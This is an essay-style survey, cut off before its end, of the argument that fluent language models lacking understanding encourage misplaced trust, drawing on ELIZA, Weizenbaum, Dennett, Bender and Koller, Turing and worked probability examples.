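# Language models that talk like native speakers without understanding: the argument that this endangers trust

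## The argument and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude put an interface around a model of this kind. The models are fluent: their output reads as a competent native speaker's language, whatever lies behind it. Some writers consider this fluency a hazard in its own right. Their argument has five steps:

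1. Language models will become nearly impossible to catch out in conversation.
2. They will still understand nothing of what they say.
3. People take fluency as a sign of understanding.
4. People will therefore trust the models in places where the models fail.
5. This misplaced trust is a central danger of such systems.

Much of the disagreement about the argument arises because "catch out", "understand" and "trust" each have more than one sense. The same experiment can seem decisive or irrelevant, depending on which sense a reader has in mind.

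### Training, and why fluency comes first

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of them, so that the model would have given that token a slightly higher probability. This procedure minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens), over a corpus that may run to trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the sentences as grammatical or true.

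Under this scheme, knowing grammar helps with nearly every sentence in the corpus, because subjects and verbs have to agree, while knowing the boiling point of ethanol helps with very few. A model should therefore learn the form of language well before it learns most of the things people do with it.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) separates formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. A formally competent speaker of English knows that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and says "the keys to the cabinet are", not "is". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on capacities that are not specific to language: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as it unfolds,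 and social reasoning. The distinction is based on evidence from neuroscience. The brain areas that respond to sentences do not respond in the same way to arithmetic or logic, and people who have lost nearly all language to a stroke can sometimes still play chess and do arithmetic.

A model can have one competence without the other. Mahowald and colleagues give the example of the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". Models could recognise its correct form and still have trouble inferring that, if the syntax has improved, the semantics has too.

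Researchers can see when a model acquires each of the two competences by testing copies saved at intervals during training. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, did this with the open model OLMo-2 7B as part of a study about brain scans. They gave each copy the opening words "Are you" and let it continue. After 1 billion tokens of training, the output was a jumble of small words and stray punctuation. At 5 billion, phrases were coherent but whole sentences were not. Well-formed prose appeared between 5 and 13 billion tokens, within roughly the first 0.3% of a training run of about 4 trillion. Performance on school mathematics, science questions and commonsense inference developed later and in a different pattern.

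Other studies find the same order. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) found that in the Pythia family of models, formal competence levelled off early, while functional competence emerged later and kept growing. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) adds that word structure and syntax come before stable representations of word meaning. Functional skills can also develop unevenly. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) used stories in which someone moves an object and another character may or may not see the move. The model must work out where that character believes the object is. Asking where the character "thinks" the object is, instead of where the character goes to get it, improved models' performance when the character had missed the move and worsened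 it when the character had seen it. In OLMo 2 this pattern emerged during pretraining, which suggests that the model had learned a stock response to words like "thinks" that could outweigh the rest of the story. All of this work uses open models, since outsiders need the saved copies, and it doesn't establish how far the later skills eventually develop.

Some gaps in knowledge remain after the grammar is in place. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the observation that spelling follows patterns and birthdays do not. They imagine using a pretrained model as a sorter, which must separate valid statements from errors in an even mixture of the two, and they prove that

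error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible wrong ones. It is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures a mismatch in the model's probabilities that is normally small after pretraining. Where the data contain no pattern to learn, sorting valid statements from wrong ones is close to guesswork, so the model must often write falsehoods in good English. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

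Later stages of training change the model's behaviour a good deal. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Reasoning training rewards the model for solving problems after writing out intermediate work. These stages can reduce falsehoods, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage them, because most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score.

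The finished product may also include search engines, databases and other tools. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites GeneGPT, a system that connects a language model to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. "It only predicts the next word" therefore describes pretraining accurately but is a poor guide to what a deployed system can do. Mahowald and colleagues' verdict that functional competence was "patchy" is also out of date. They last revised their text in April 2024, and Keller and Eisenmann note that by the summer of 2025 language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

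### Two ways to catch out a model

Catching out a model can mean showing that it is a machine. Alan Turing proposed the best-known way to do this, the Turing test, in 1950. In the three-party version, a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and must say which is the person. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. A rate of 50% means that judges do no better than chance. Recent models have reached this rate in short conversations.

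Catching out a model can also mean showing that it does not understand what it says, even when the questioner already knows it is a machine. In May 2025, for example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is 1, but in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3.

A model can be good at answering correctly and bad at passing as a person, or the reverse. If a judge asks both hidden parties to multiply two nine-digit numbers and one replies correctly within a second, the judge can tell from the speed and accuracy that it is the machine. A model that makes the mistakes people make, however, may pass as a person while getting a great deal wrong.

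An error also doesn't by itself show that a model lacks understanding. DeepSeek-V3 received tokens rather than letters, so its miscount may have more to do with that input format than with whether it has the concept of counting. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. These errors show that the model lacked the correct date and failed to acknowledge this, but they don't establish whether it has any grasp of what a birthday is.

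### What "understanding" can mean

In *Machine understanding*, a 2026 survey of definitions, Chen, Grimm and colleagues advise anyone who asks whether a machine understands to say which system they mean and what it is supposed to understand. They sort accounts of understanding into two main families. On ability-based accounts, to understand something is to perform well with it, for example by using a word correctly in new contexts or answering questions about what would happen if things were different. On model-based accounts, understanding depends on what is inside the system, such as a representation that mirrors the structure of the thing understood.

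The paper's example is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², ignoring air friction, and gets 76%. LOOK-UP understands falling objects better if understanding *is* test performance. But someone who treats performance only as *evidence* of understanding can prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance, which the table lacks. A defender of the ability-based view can reply that LOOK-UP fails when both programs are tested on a time missing from the table.

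Either kind of account can include extra conditions. Perhaps a system can understand strawberries only if a suitable chain of causes links it to actual strawberries, though people disagree about whether training on text by writers who have eaten strawberries is enough. Understanding may also require experience, as a mother implies when she tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl does not yet know what love is.

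Lin draws a simpler distinction that is useful for the argument about trust. Functional understanding is the ability to use a concept correctly across many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Human-like understanding means grasping meaning as people do, through perception, action or experience. Functional understanding is close to the ability-based accounts, while human-like understanding adds conditions about history or experience. Model-based accounts don't fit neatly under either label, since a network might contain an accurate internal model of something without having a body or any experience.

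Step 2, that the models understand nothing, means something different under each reading. Lin holds that current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the human-like kind. Keller and Eisenmann think it is too early to rule out understanding in language models, and they object to treating it as something a system either has at the human level or lacks altogether. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, is the classic attempt to show that perfect conversation would not be enough for understanding.

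### From fluency to trust

Step 3 concerns people rather than machines. Its standard illustration is ELIZA, a program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966 in *ELIZA, a computer program for the study of natural language communication*. ELIZA searched a typed sentence for keywords, broke the sentence apart by a rule attached to a keyword it found, and assembled a reply by another rule. For example, a rule for "I am" can put whatever follows after "How long have you been". If the program also swaps "my" for "your", someone who types "I am worried about my exams" gets the sympathetic-looking question "How long have you been worried about your exams?" ELIZA's best-known rules imitated a psychotherapist, a role in which repeating the other person's words back seems natural. By many accounts, early users nevertheless believed that it understood them.

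The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with thought or feeling because it produces apt language. Mahowald and colleagues describe the inference as a fallacy, "good at language -> good at thought". They trace it to ordinary experience. Until recently, only people produced long stretches of coherent text, and the inference is usually right about people. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about examinations. A high mark on the bar exam is decent evidence that a law graduate understands law, partly because of what else is usually true of someone who gets one. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth without any experience of legal practice, so trusting it as one would trust a graduate with the same mark could be a mistake.

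In step 4, trust means willingness to depend on a system or person without checking. A stronger sense of trust also includes expecting good will or responsibility from the other party, which may or may not be sensible with software. Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about the system. A clerk who must send out a chatbot's summaries for her job relies on them even if she thinks they are rubbish. Overreliance is acting on a wrong output that one could have doubted.

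Calibration is the match between how confident someone is in an answer and how often such answers are right. A user who feels 80% sure of each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if eighty of them are correct. Researchers also use the term for the fit between the probabilities a model assigns and the facts, but Step 4 is about the user's calibration. To support the argument, evidence has to show that people are more confident than the system's accuracy warrants, or that they act on errors they could have caught. Evidence that people trust chatbots is not enough by itself, because a system may deserve a great deal of trust.

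### Which steps are empirical

Steps 1 and 3 are empirical. Researchers can test step 1, the prediction about catching models out, once they decide what they are trying to expose, who the judge is and how long the conversation lasts. To test step 3, they can vary how fluent an answer is, keep its accuracy fixed, and see what readers conclude.

Step 2 depends partly on what should count as understanding, which no experiment will settle. The definition also affects whether steps 1 and 2 are compatible. If understanding consists in performance, a machine whose grasp nobody could ever fault on any task would understand, and the two steps could not both be true of it. If understanding also requires a certain inner structure, history or experience, both could be true. Given a definition, much of the rest is a matter of evidence, though less so if the definition requires experience, which researchers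 have no agreed way to measure.

Step 4 is an empirical claim about behaviour, but it relies on an assumption, omitted from the numbered version, that a lack of understanding leads to failures users will not expect. A machine without human-like understanding might still be reliable, and people who understand a subject still make mistakes in it. Step 5 combines facts with a value judgment. Investigators can count the cases in which misplaced trust did harm and estimate how severe the harm was. To rank that harm as "central", they would also have to compare it with other dangers, such as deliberate misuse, and decide how much each kind of damage matters.

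## The case that fluency without understanding is a central danger

Some writers who warn about fluent machines expect people to believe a machine when it is wrong, while others think people should make certain decisions themselves even when the machine is right. None of the texts below sets out all five steps of the argument, so the strongest version of the case combines points from sixty years of writing about very different machines.

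### Weizenbaum's two warnings

The psychotherapist's role suited ELIZA because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient says she went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", she assumes he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. She credits him with knowledge and reasoning that, as Weizenbaum pointed out in 1966, are her own contribution to the conversation, and she gives a program the same credit when it replies in the same way.

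Weizenbaum also saw a practical consequence. In a passage quoted in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program, he observed that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that somebody had to judge whether to believe it. ELIZA showed how easily a program could create "the illusion of understanding, hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility", and he warned that "a certain danger lurks there". His warning is a cautious version of steps 3 and 4.

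According to the same history, Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for experiments on how people interpret machines. One idea was to degrade the program's performance in stages to find the point at which users stopped believing in it. He never ran these experiments. The history also maintains that the illusion involves no abnormal error, since people constantly interpret what others tell them and could not function otherwise.

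By 1976, when he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum's view had hardened. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* retells his story that when his secretary first tried ELIZA, she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. He wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, by contrast, promoted computer therapy, and the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths where anyone could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session.

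The book's main warning, however, is about what computers should do, regardless of what they can do. Weizenbaum thought they should not make judicial decisions or psychiatric judgments. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes his reason: even a computer's correct decisions in these matters would rest on grounds that "no human being should be willing to accept". The longer extract in *Judging Computation* makes plain that he considered the limit ethical. Nobody knew how to make computers wise, so he argued that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

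On this view, a program that handed down the same sentences as an excellent judge would still be objectionable. One reason is that, as Weizenbaum wrote in 1972, no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", so a person who wants to contest a decision has nobody to argue with.

John McCarthy, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and replied that computer psychotherapy would be moral if it cured people. That is a fair reply to a blanket ban, but a much weaker answer to the worry of 1966. A patient's feeling that the program understands her is poor evidence that it is curing her, so someone would still have to test whether it is.

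### Dennett on authority and competence

In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) thought that people were giving up control to "artificial agents that can't think", and that the fear of more intelligent machines taking over distracted from this more immediate problem. People give up control gradually, and each step makes sense. It would be silly to do long sums on paper when a calculator is available, and a satellite navigation system tracks a driver's position better than the driver does.

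Dennett was far more willing than Weizenbaum to rely on machines. He wrote that if a diagnostic system proves better than human experts, doctors will have a moral obligation to use its results, whether or not it thinks. He saw nothing wrong with handing over mental drudgery so long as people don't delude themselves about the machines or let their own skills decay.

He doubted that people would meet the first condition. The limits of a valuable assistant are hard to imagine and harder to keep in mind, and people tend to overestimate how much such systems understand, as they did with ELIZA. They will therefore be tempted to ask for more than the system can do and to trust the results when they shouldn't. He concluded that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

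The words "beyond their competence" matter because people don't mind that a calculator lacks understanding. They also suggest why a lack of understanding should lead to failures that users do not expect, which the numbered argument leaves open. People use understanding to estimate where competence ends. Someone who understands chemistry can usually handle a chemistry question she has never seen, so it is reasonable to extend trust from the questions she has answered to the ones she hasn't. If a machine answers familiar questions by some other means, trusting it with unfamiliar ones may be a mistake.

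Dennett asserts steps 2 to 5 in his own terms, but he is writing about machines in general. He does not predict that anyone will be unable to catch them out in conversation, and his later warning about "counterfeit people" is about impersonation.

### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument for step 2 comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents. An intent is what the speaker wants to achieve, and it normally concerns something outside language, such as getting a window opened. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A model trained only on text sees only form, so Bender and Koller argue that it has no way to learn meaning.

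"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates fluency without understanding with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. It notices that certain words appear in similar contexts, and after listening for a long time, it can accurately predict how B will respond to A. But O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, because it has never seen the things the words stand for.

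One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. How well this works depends on what A wants to talk about. Most evenings the two islanders had traded remarks about their day, and O can probably keep this up, since such messages are mainly social and need only be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how B got on with it. O can't build the catapult or work out what would happen if it did. But B had often answered such messages with warm congratulations, so O sends some. A may well be satisfied, but if so, Bender and Koller say, it is because A alone gives the reply its meaning.

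Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller remark that A would now discover the deception if she had time. They also typed A's plea into GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and got continuations that would not have helped her.

Since Bender and Koller grant the octopus great intelligence, its failure must come from what it had to learn from. This is the story's strength, but critics can also attack it on this point. O only overheard two people chatting, while a modern model trains on trillions of tokens, including a great deal of advice about bears, and current chatbots answer A's question sensibly. A defender can reply that the text will still fail to cover some other emergency, but would then have to say which one.

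The octopus story counts against step 1, because Bender and Koller expect the lack of understanding to show sooner or later. The story is alarming because it shows when A's life depends on the reply. Her confidence in her correspondent comes from hundreds of pleasant evenings in which almost any coherent reply would do, and she carries it over to the emergency. Bender and Koller use the story to criticize loose claims about "understanding" in their own field, not to make an argument about public trust, but it closely fits Dennett's worry.

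### Parrots and bluffers

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, connect fluency without understanding to harm. They use "stochastic parrot" to mean a language model that stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to what they mean. They argue that models had done well on tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues. For example, if the right answers in a test contain the word "not" more often than the wrong ones, a model can score well by looking for "not", and its score will drop when the testers remove the imbalance.

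"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" explains why people are taken in much as Weizenbaum did. Listeners make sense of speech by working out what the speaker believes and intends, and they do the same with a model's output, so coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". The paper's example comes from two researchers on extremism, who asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company. The output described the group's leader, Dmitry Utkin, as a former military intelligence officer and a member of the Russian parliament since 2016. Utkin had been an intelligence officer but never sat in parliament, and a reader could not tell from the style which detail was false.

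Bender, Gebru and colleagues conclude that seemingly coherent language, together with human biases, raises the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This covers steps 2, 3 and 4 of the argument. They don't rank misplaced trust above the other hazards, and they give much of their attention to prejudice in the training data. Bender (2023) took a stronger position on medicine in a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital, calling the models "misleadingly fluent" and saying there were almost no appropriate uses for them.

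Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tried to show the lack of understanding directly. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague with access ran a fairly small number of prompts for them. In one, the reader pours cranberry juice, absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, cannot smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained trousers owns a clean and expensive bathing suit, and in GPT-3's continuation he wears it to court. Marcus and Davis concluded in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that "you can never really trust what it says".

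Examples like these are weaker evidence than they look. The GPT-3 of 2020 continued texts, and in fiction a thirsty person who cannot smell his drink often does come to harm, so the ending may be apt as a story even though it is absurd as a claim about juice. Marcus and Davis also report that GPT-3 correctly chose "safe" when they recast the juice problem as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They argue that a user cannot know in advance which wording will get the right answer, even if an optimist would take this result as proof that the model had the knowledge all along. This argument has held up better than the bathing suit example. Later models showed a similar sensitivity when Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave them stories about moved objects, where the choice of a single verb could raise or lower performance.

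The philosopher Shannon Vallor compared GPT-3 to a job applicant who gets through a first interview by repeating impressive phrases from the chief executive's memoir. She explains what GPT-3 lacks differently from Bender and Koller. She describes understanding as "not an act but a labor", in which people spend their lives building up a view of the world with others and keeping it consistent under pressure. When GPT-3 wrote an essay on whether AI can be conscious, it reversed its position every few sentences. Vallor concluded in *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep* that it was taking no part in that labor.

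Unlike the other critics of GPT-3, Vallor also predicted that more stable and adaptable forms of "unthinking intelligence" would replace such unreliable systems, and that these would look far more attractive as a source of decisions and even of government. She therefore worried about what would happen when the machines improved. Her deepest concern, though, was that people would stop doing the work of understanding for themselves, which would be a loss even if the machines never misled anyone.

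Vallor had published a shorter version in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a 2020 collection of nine philosophers' reactions to the model by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. In the same collection, Carlos Montemayor argued that conversation between people depends on trust, background knowledge and common ground, and that without these GPT-3's output feels "unnatural and potentially manipulative". This does not support the whole argument, because Montemayor describes unease, and people who feel uneasy are less likely to trust the model, at least while the feeling lasts.

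Henry Shevlin gives the argument better support. He had GPT-3 generate a mock interview with the late novelist Terry Pratchett, and the Pratchett character began to plead for help. Shevlin knew he was not dealing with a mind, but he still felt "a twinge of obligation" to comfort the character. This is one person's report, and it concerns sympathy rather than belief in what a model asserts. Still, it suggests that knowing how the system works does not always protect people from its influence. David Chalmers drew a more hopeful lesson from GPT-3. He saw "hints of general intelligence" in it but left open whether it understood anything.

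### How fluency stops being evidence

Critics easily got the language models of 2020 and 2021 to make crude errors, and Douglas Hofstadter was still doing so with nonsense questions in 2022. Two mechanisms could keep the danger from shrinking as models improve and make fewer such errors. The numbers used to illustrate both are invented.

The first mechanism concerns what a listener can learn from fluent speech. By Bayes' rule,

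odds after hearing fluent talk = odds before × (share of those who understand who are fluent ÷ share of those who don't understand who are fluent).

Suppose that 90% of speakers who understand a subject can talk fluently about it, but only 5% of those who don't understand it can. Fluency is then excellent evidence of understanding, because it is 18 times as common among speakers who understand. A listener who starts with even odds that a speaker understands should move to odds of 18 to 1, or a probability of about 95%, after hearing the speaker talk fluently.

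Now suppose that language models are among the speakers, and nearly every speaker can talk fluently about the subject, with or without understanding it. The ratio falls to about 1, so the listener should stay at 50%. If she still multiplies the odds by 18 out of habit, she will be 95% sure that a speaker understands the subject when only half of them do. The error can be larger when understanding is rare. If only one speaker in ten understands the subject, she will be 67% sure when she should be 10% sure.

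In this calculation, "understands" can mean just "is likely to be right about this subject", and the arithmetic is the same. Someone who thinks that language models understand a good deal can therefore still accept the mechanism, provided that the models can be as fluent on subjects where they are unreliable, such as people's birthdays, as on subjects where they are reliable.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, state the same idea without the arithmetic. They trace the habit of inferring thought from language back at least to Descartes, who held that using words aptly in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Now that language models use words in this way too, Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind a text, by analogy with seeing a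 face in a cloud. They add that the impression may sometimes be correct, since the term only refers to a gap between how strong the impression is and how much evidence supports it.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think it important that the impression of talking to someone disappears quickly with ELIZA but persists with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that an impression isn't justified just because it lasts longer. Better performance might make the ELIZA effect stronger. Both sides can accept that the impression now collapses less often for users.

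The most serious objection to the mechanism is that people can judge a system by its record instead of its fluency, as they do with calculators. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year knows roughly where it is good and where it isn't, and this knowledge can replace the evidence that fluency no longer provides. Dennett's remarks on diagnosis assume that people can establish such a record.

But a track record takes more work to establish than it seems to. If a user checks 59 answers and finds every one correct, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 5%. A system that was wrong 5% of the time would get 59 independent answers right less than one time in twenty. To rule out an error rate above 1%, she would need about 300 correct answers with no mistakes. Most users check far fewer, and they check the ones that are easy to check. The calculation also assumes that the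 checked answers are a fair sample of those she will rely on later. A's long evenings of small talk were not a fair sample of emergencies, and the two versions of the juice question show that a record with one wording may not carry over to another.

The objection is still partly right. A hospital or a software company can run thousands of test cases and repeat them when the model changes. The danger is greatest for a person alone with a chatbot, asking about something she cannot check, and smaller for an institution willing to pay for testing.

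### How errors lose their warning signs

The second mechanism is that if improvement removes the absurd errors first, the ones that remain will be harder to notice. Nobody would follow GPT-3's advice to wear a bathing suit to court, but a reader might believe the false claim that Utkin has a seat in parliament.

Suppose a cruder system is wrong 20% of the time, and four in five of its errors look odd enough for readers to notice. Readers will miss the error in 4% of its answers (20% × 1/5). Now suppose a better system is wrong only 5% of the time, but only one in twenty of its errors looks odd. Readers will miss the error in 4.75% of its answers (5% × 19/20). The better system makes a quarter as many errors, but readers are left with slightly more unnoticed errors overall.

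| Out of 2,000 answers | Cruder system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong and visibly odd | 320 | 5 |
| Wrong and unnoticed | 80 | 95 |
| Answers that look right | 1,680 | 1,995 |
| Share of those that are wrong | 1 in 21 | 1 in 21 |

The last row shows that if a reader rejects every odd answer and believes the rest, the answers she accepts are equally likely to be wrong with either system. The better system does give her more usable answers.

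She may also be more careful with the cruder system, because it gives her an absurd answer about one time in six, while the better one does so once in 400. If the absurd answers lead her to check the plausible ones too, and she catches half of the cruder system's 80 hidden errors, 40 remain, compared with 95 for the better system. It would take experiments to find out whether real users behave this way.

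How odd an error looks also depends on the reader. A specialist in Russian politics would have questioned the claim about Utkin. The people who most need to ask usually know the least about the subject, so they will see the fewest warning signs.

The better system may still do less harm, because it gave 300 fewer wrong answers. Even the visibly odd errors wasted time, and some readers would have believed them. The comparison also depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If more than one in five of the better system's errors were visibly odd, it would leave fewer hidden errors than the cruder one. It would also do so if its total error rate fell below 4%, even if every remaining error were hidden. So hidden errors cannot keep rising indefinitely as a system improves, but for part of that improvement it can become more accurate and less safe.

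A defender of the argument can answer that as a system improves, people ask it more questions, and more important ones, which is what Dennett meant by ceding authority. If the hidden error rate falls from 4% to 1% while the number of questions rises from 2,000 to 20,000, the number of hidden errors rises from 80 to 200. The harm may rise even faster if the earlier questions were about film plots and the new ones are about medicines.

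This answer is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the many correct answers that people got to the 18,000 additional questions. Without the machine, they would have settled those questions some other way, perhaps by asking someone who was wrong more often. A clinic that adopted the better system could therefore have more mistakes caused by misplaced trust in a machine than before, but fewer mistakes overall.

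## The case that conversation this good requires understanding

Defenders of an older view say that steps 1 and 2 of the argument cannot both be true, because anyone who freely questions a machine that understands nothing will find this out. Bender and Koller agree that questioning would expose such a machine, since their octopus has nothing useful to offer when the bear attacks. They deny that a system trained only on text could withstand such questioning. Defenders of the older view think a machine could, and that it would then deserve to be credited with understanding.

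### Turing's oral examination

Alan Turing made the case in 1950, in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written the sonnet. Turing answered that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. Nobody can inspect other people's feelings either, so everyone settles for "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

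He added that examiners already use an oral examination, the viva voce, to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing imagined one for a machine whose sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The machine agrees that Mr Pickwick reminds it, in a way, of Christmas, and the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

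These answers draw on metre, on what a compliment is for, and on how people use general phrases. Each question also depends on the answer before it, so a machine could answer few of them from a stock of ready-made remarks about sonnets. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that kept giving such answers "an easy contrivance". He did not claim to have shown that it would feel anything. He thought most people who raised Jefferson's objection would drop it once they saw that it also left them no grounds for believing in other people's minds.

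Turing's own questions are no longer much use, because they are almost certainly in the training data of current models. An examiner today has to make up new ones.

Turing also wanted to exclude machines that merely perform tricks. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into a form fixed in advance. ELIZA would not have qualified, because it followed scripted rules. A language model is harder to classify, because nobody writes its replies beforehand, but pretraining rewards it for imitating human writing.

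### Dennett's quick probe

Dennett defended Turing's test thirty years before he warned about "clueless machines". *Can Machines Think?* (2004), a reprint of a 1985 chapter, relies on what he called the quick-probe assumption, that nothing could win the unrestricted imitation game without also being able to do countless other clearly intelligent things. The conversation is a small sample from which the judge draws a conclusion about everything she did not ask.

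One of his examples came from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." "They" refers to the group, but if "feared" replaces "advocated", it refers to the committee. Grammar does not determine which is meant, so a reader has to know something about committees and parades. A judge can invent such sentences on any subject, and no programmer could prepare a machine for each one separately.

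Dennett also compared the test to a quick check for great cities. A city passes if, on a random day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. These things don't make a city great, but it is hard for a city to have them all without having a great deal else. A billionaire could still cheat by hiring musicians, athletes and a chef for Great Falls, Montana, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. The check is reliable only if nobody sets out to pass it, and this is a worry with products whose developers train them on people's ratings of their conversation.

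Dennett's two positions are consistent because they concern different tests. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a short summary written soon after the chapter appeared, reports its conclusions that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions of it are everywhere. People who cede authority to clueless machines have usually seen them pass a weakened version, such as a demonstration or a few weeks of easy questions. But if a machine passed the unrestricted test, Dennett's own assumption would commit him to saying that it was not clueless.

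An experiment involving Dennett himself shows how weak a restricted test can be. For *Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers trained GPT-3 further on Dennett's writings, put ten philosophical questions to the real Dennett, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. Experts on his work told his answers from the model's more often than chance, but much less often than the researchers had expected. Ordinary participants were near chance. This was the same GPT-3 that had written a story in which someone dies after drinking cranberry juice. The experts read finished answers and could not ask follow-up questions.

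The strength of the unrestricted test depends on who asks the questions. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) recounts Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford's 1995 objection that when a machine passes, nobody can tell whether it was intelligent or the interrogator was not clever enough. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives a reason to take this objection seriously. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, in patterns unfamiliar from people. A judge who tests a machine as she would test a person may therefore miss its weaknesses. She is free to look anywhere, as Dennett could reply, but a pass is much less informative when she doesn't know where to look.

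### What it takes to predict a detective story

Turing and Dennett based their arguments on what a machine can do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, have based theirs on how language models learn. They argue that a system that predicts text well enough must represent what the text is about.

Sutskever's best-known example, from a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, is a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone in a room and says "the murderer is", and the next word is a name. To predict that name reliably in novels it has never seen, a model has to keep track of who was where, who knew what, and which witness lied.

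The mathematics of training supports part of this. If p is the true distribution of next tokens in a given context and q is the model's, the average loss is

H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. D(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match exactly. If a fact about the story changes what the author is likely to write next, ignoring that fact raises D(p‖q), so training pushes the model to take it into account.

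A simple version of this happens with single words. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, explains that a network can complete sentences better if it treats similar words alike. It has limited room to represent words, so it groups them by meaning without being given their definitions. Popescu-Belis concludes that language models may understand language "in their own ways".

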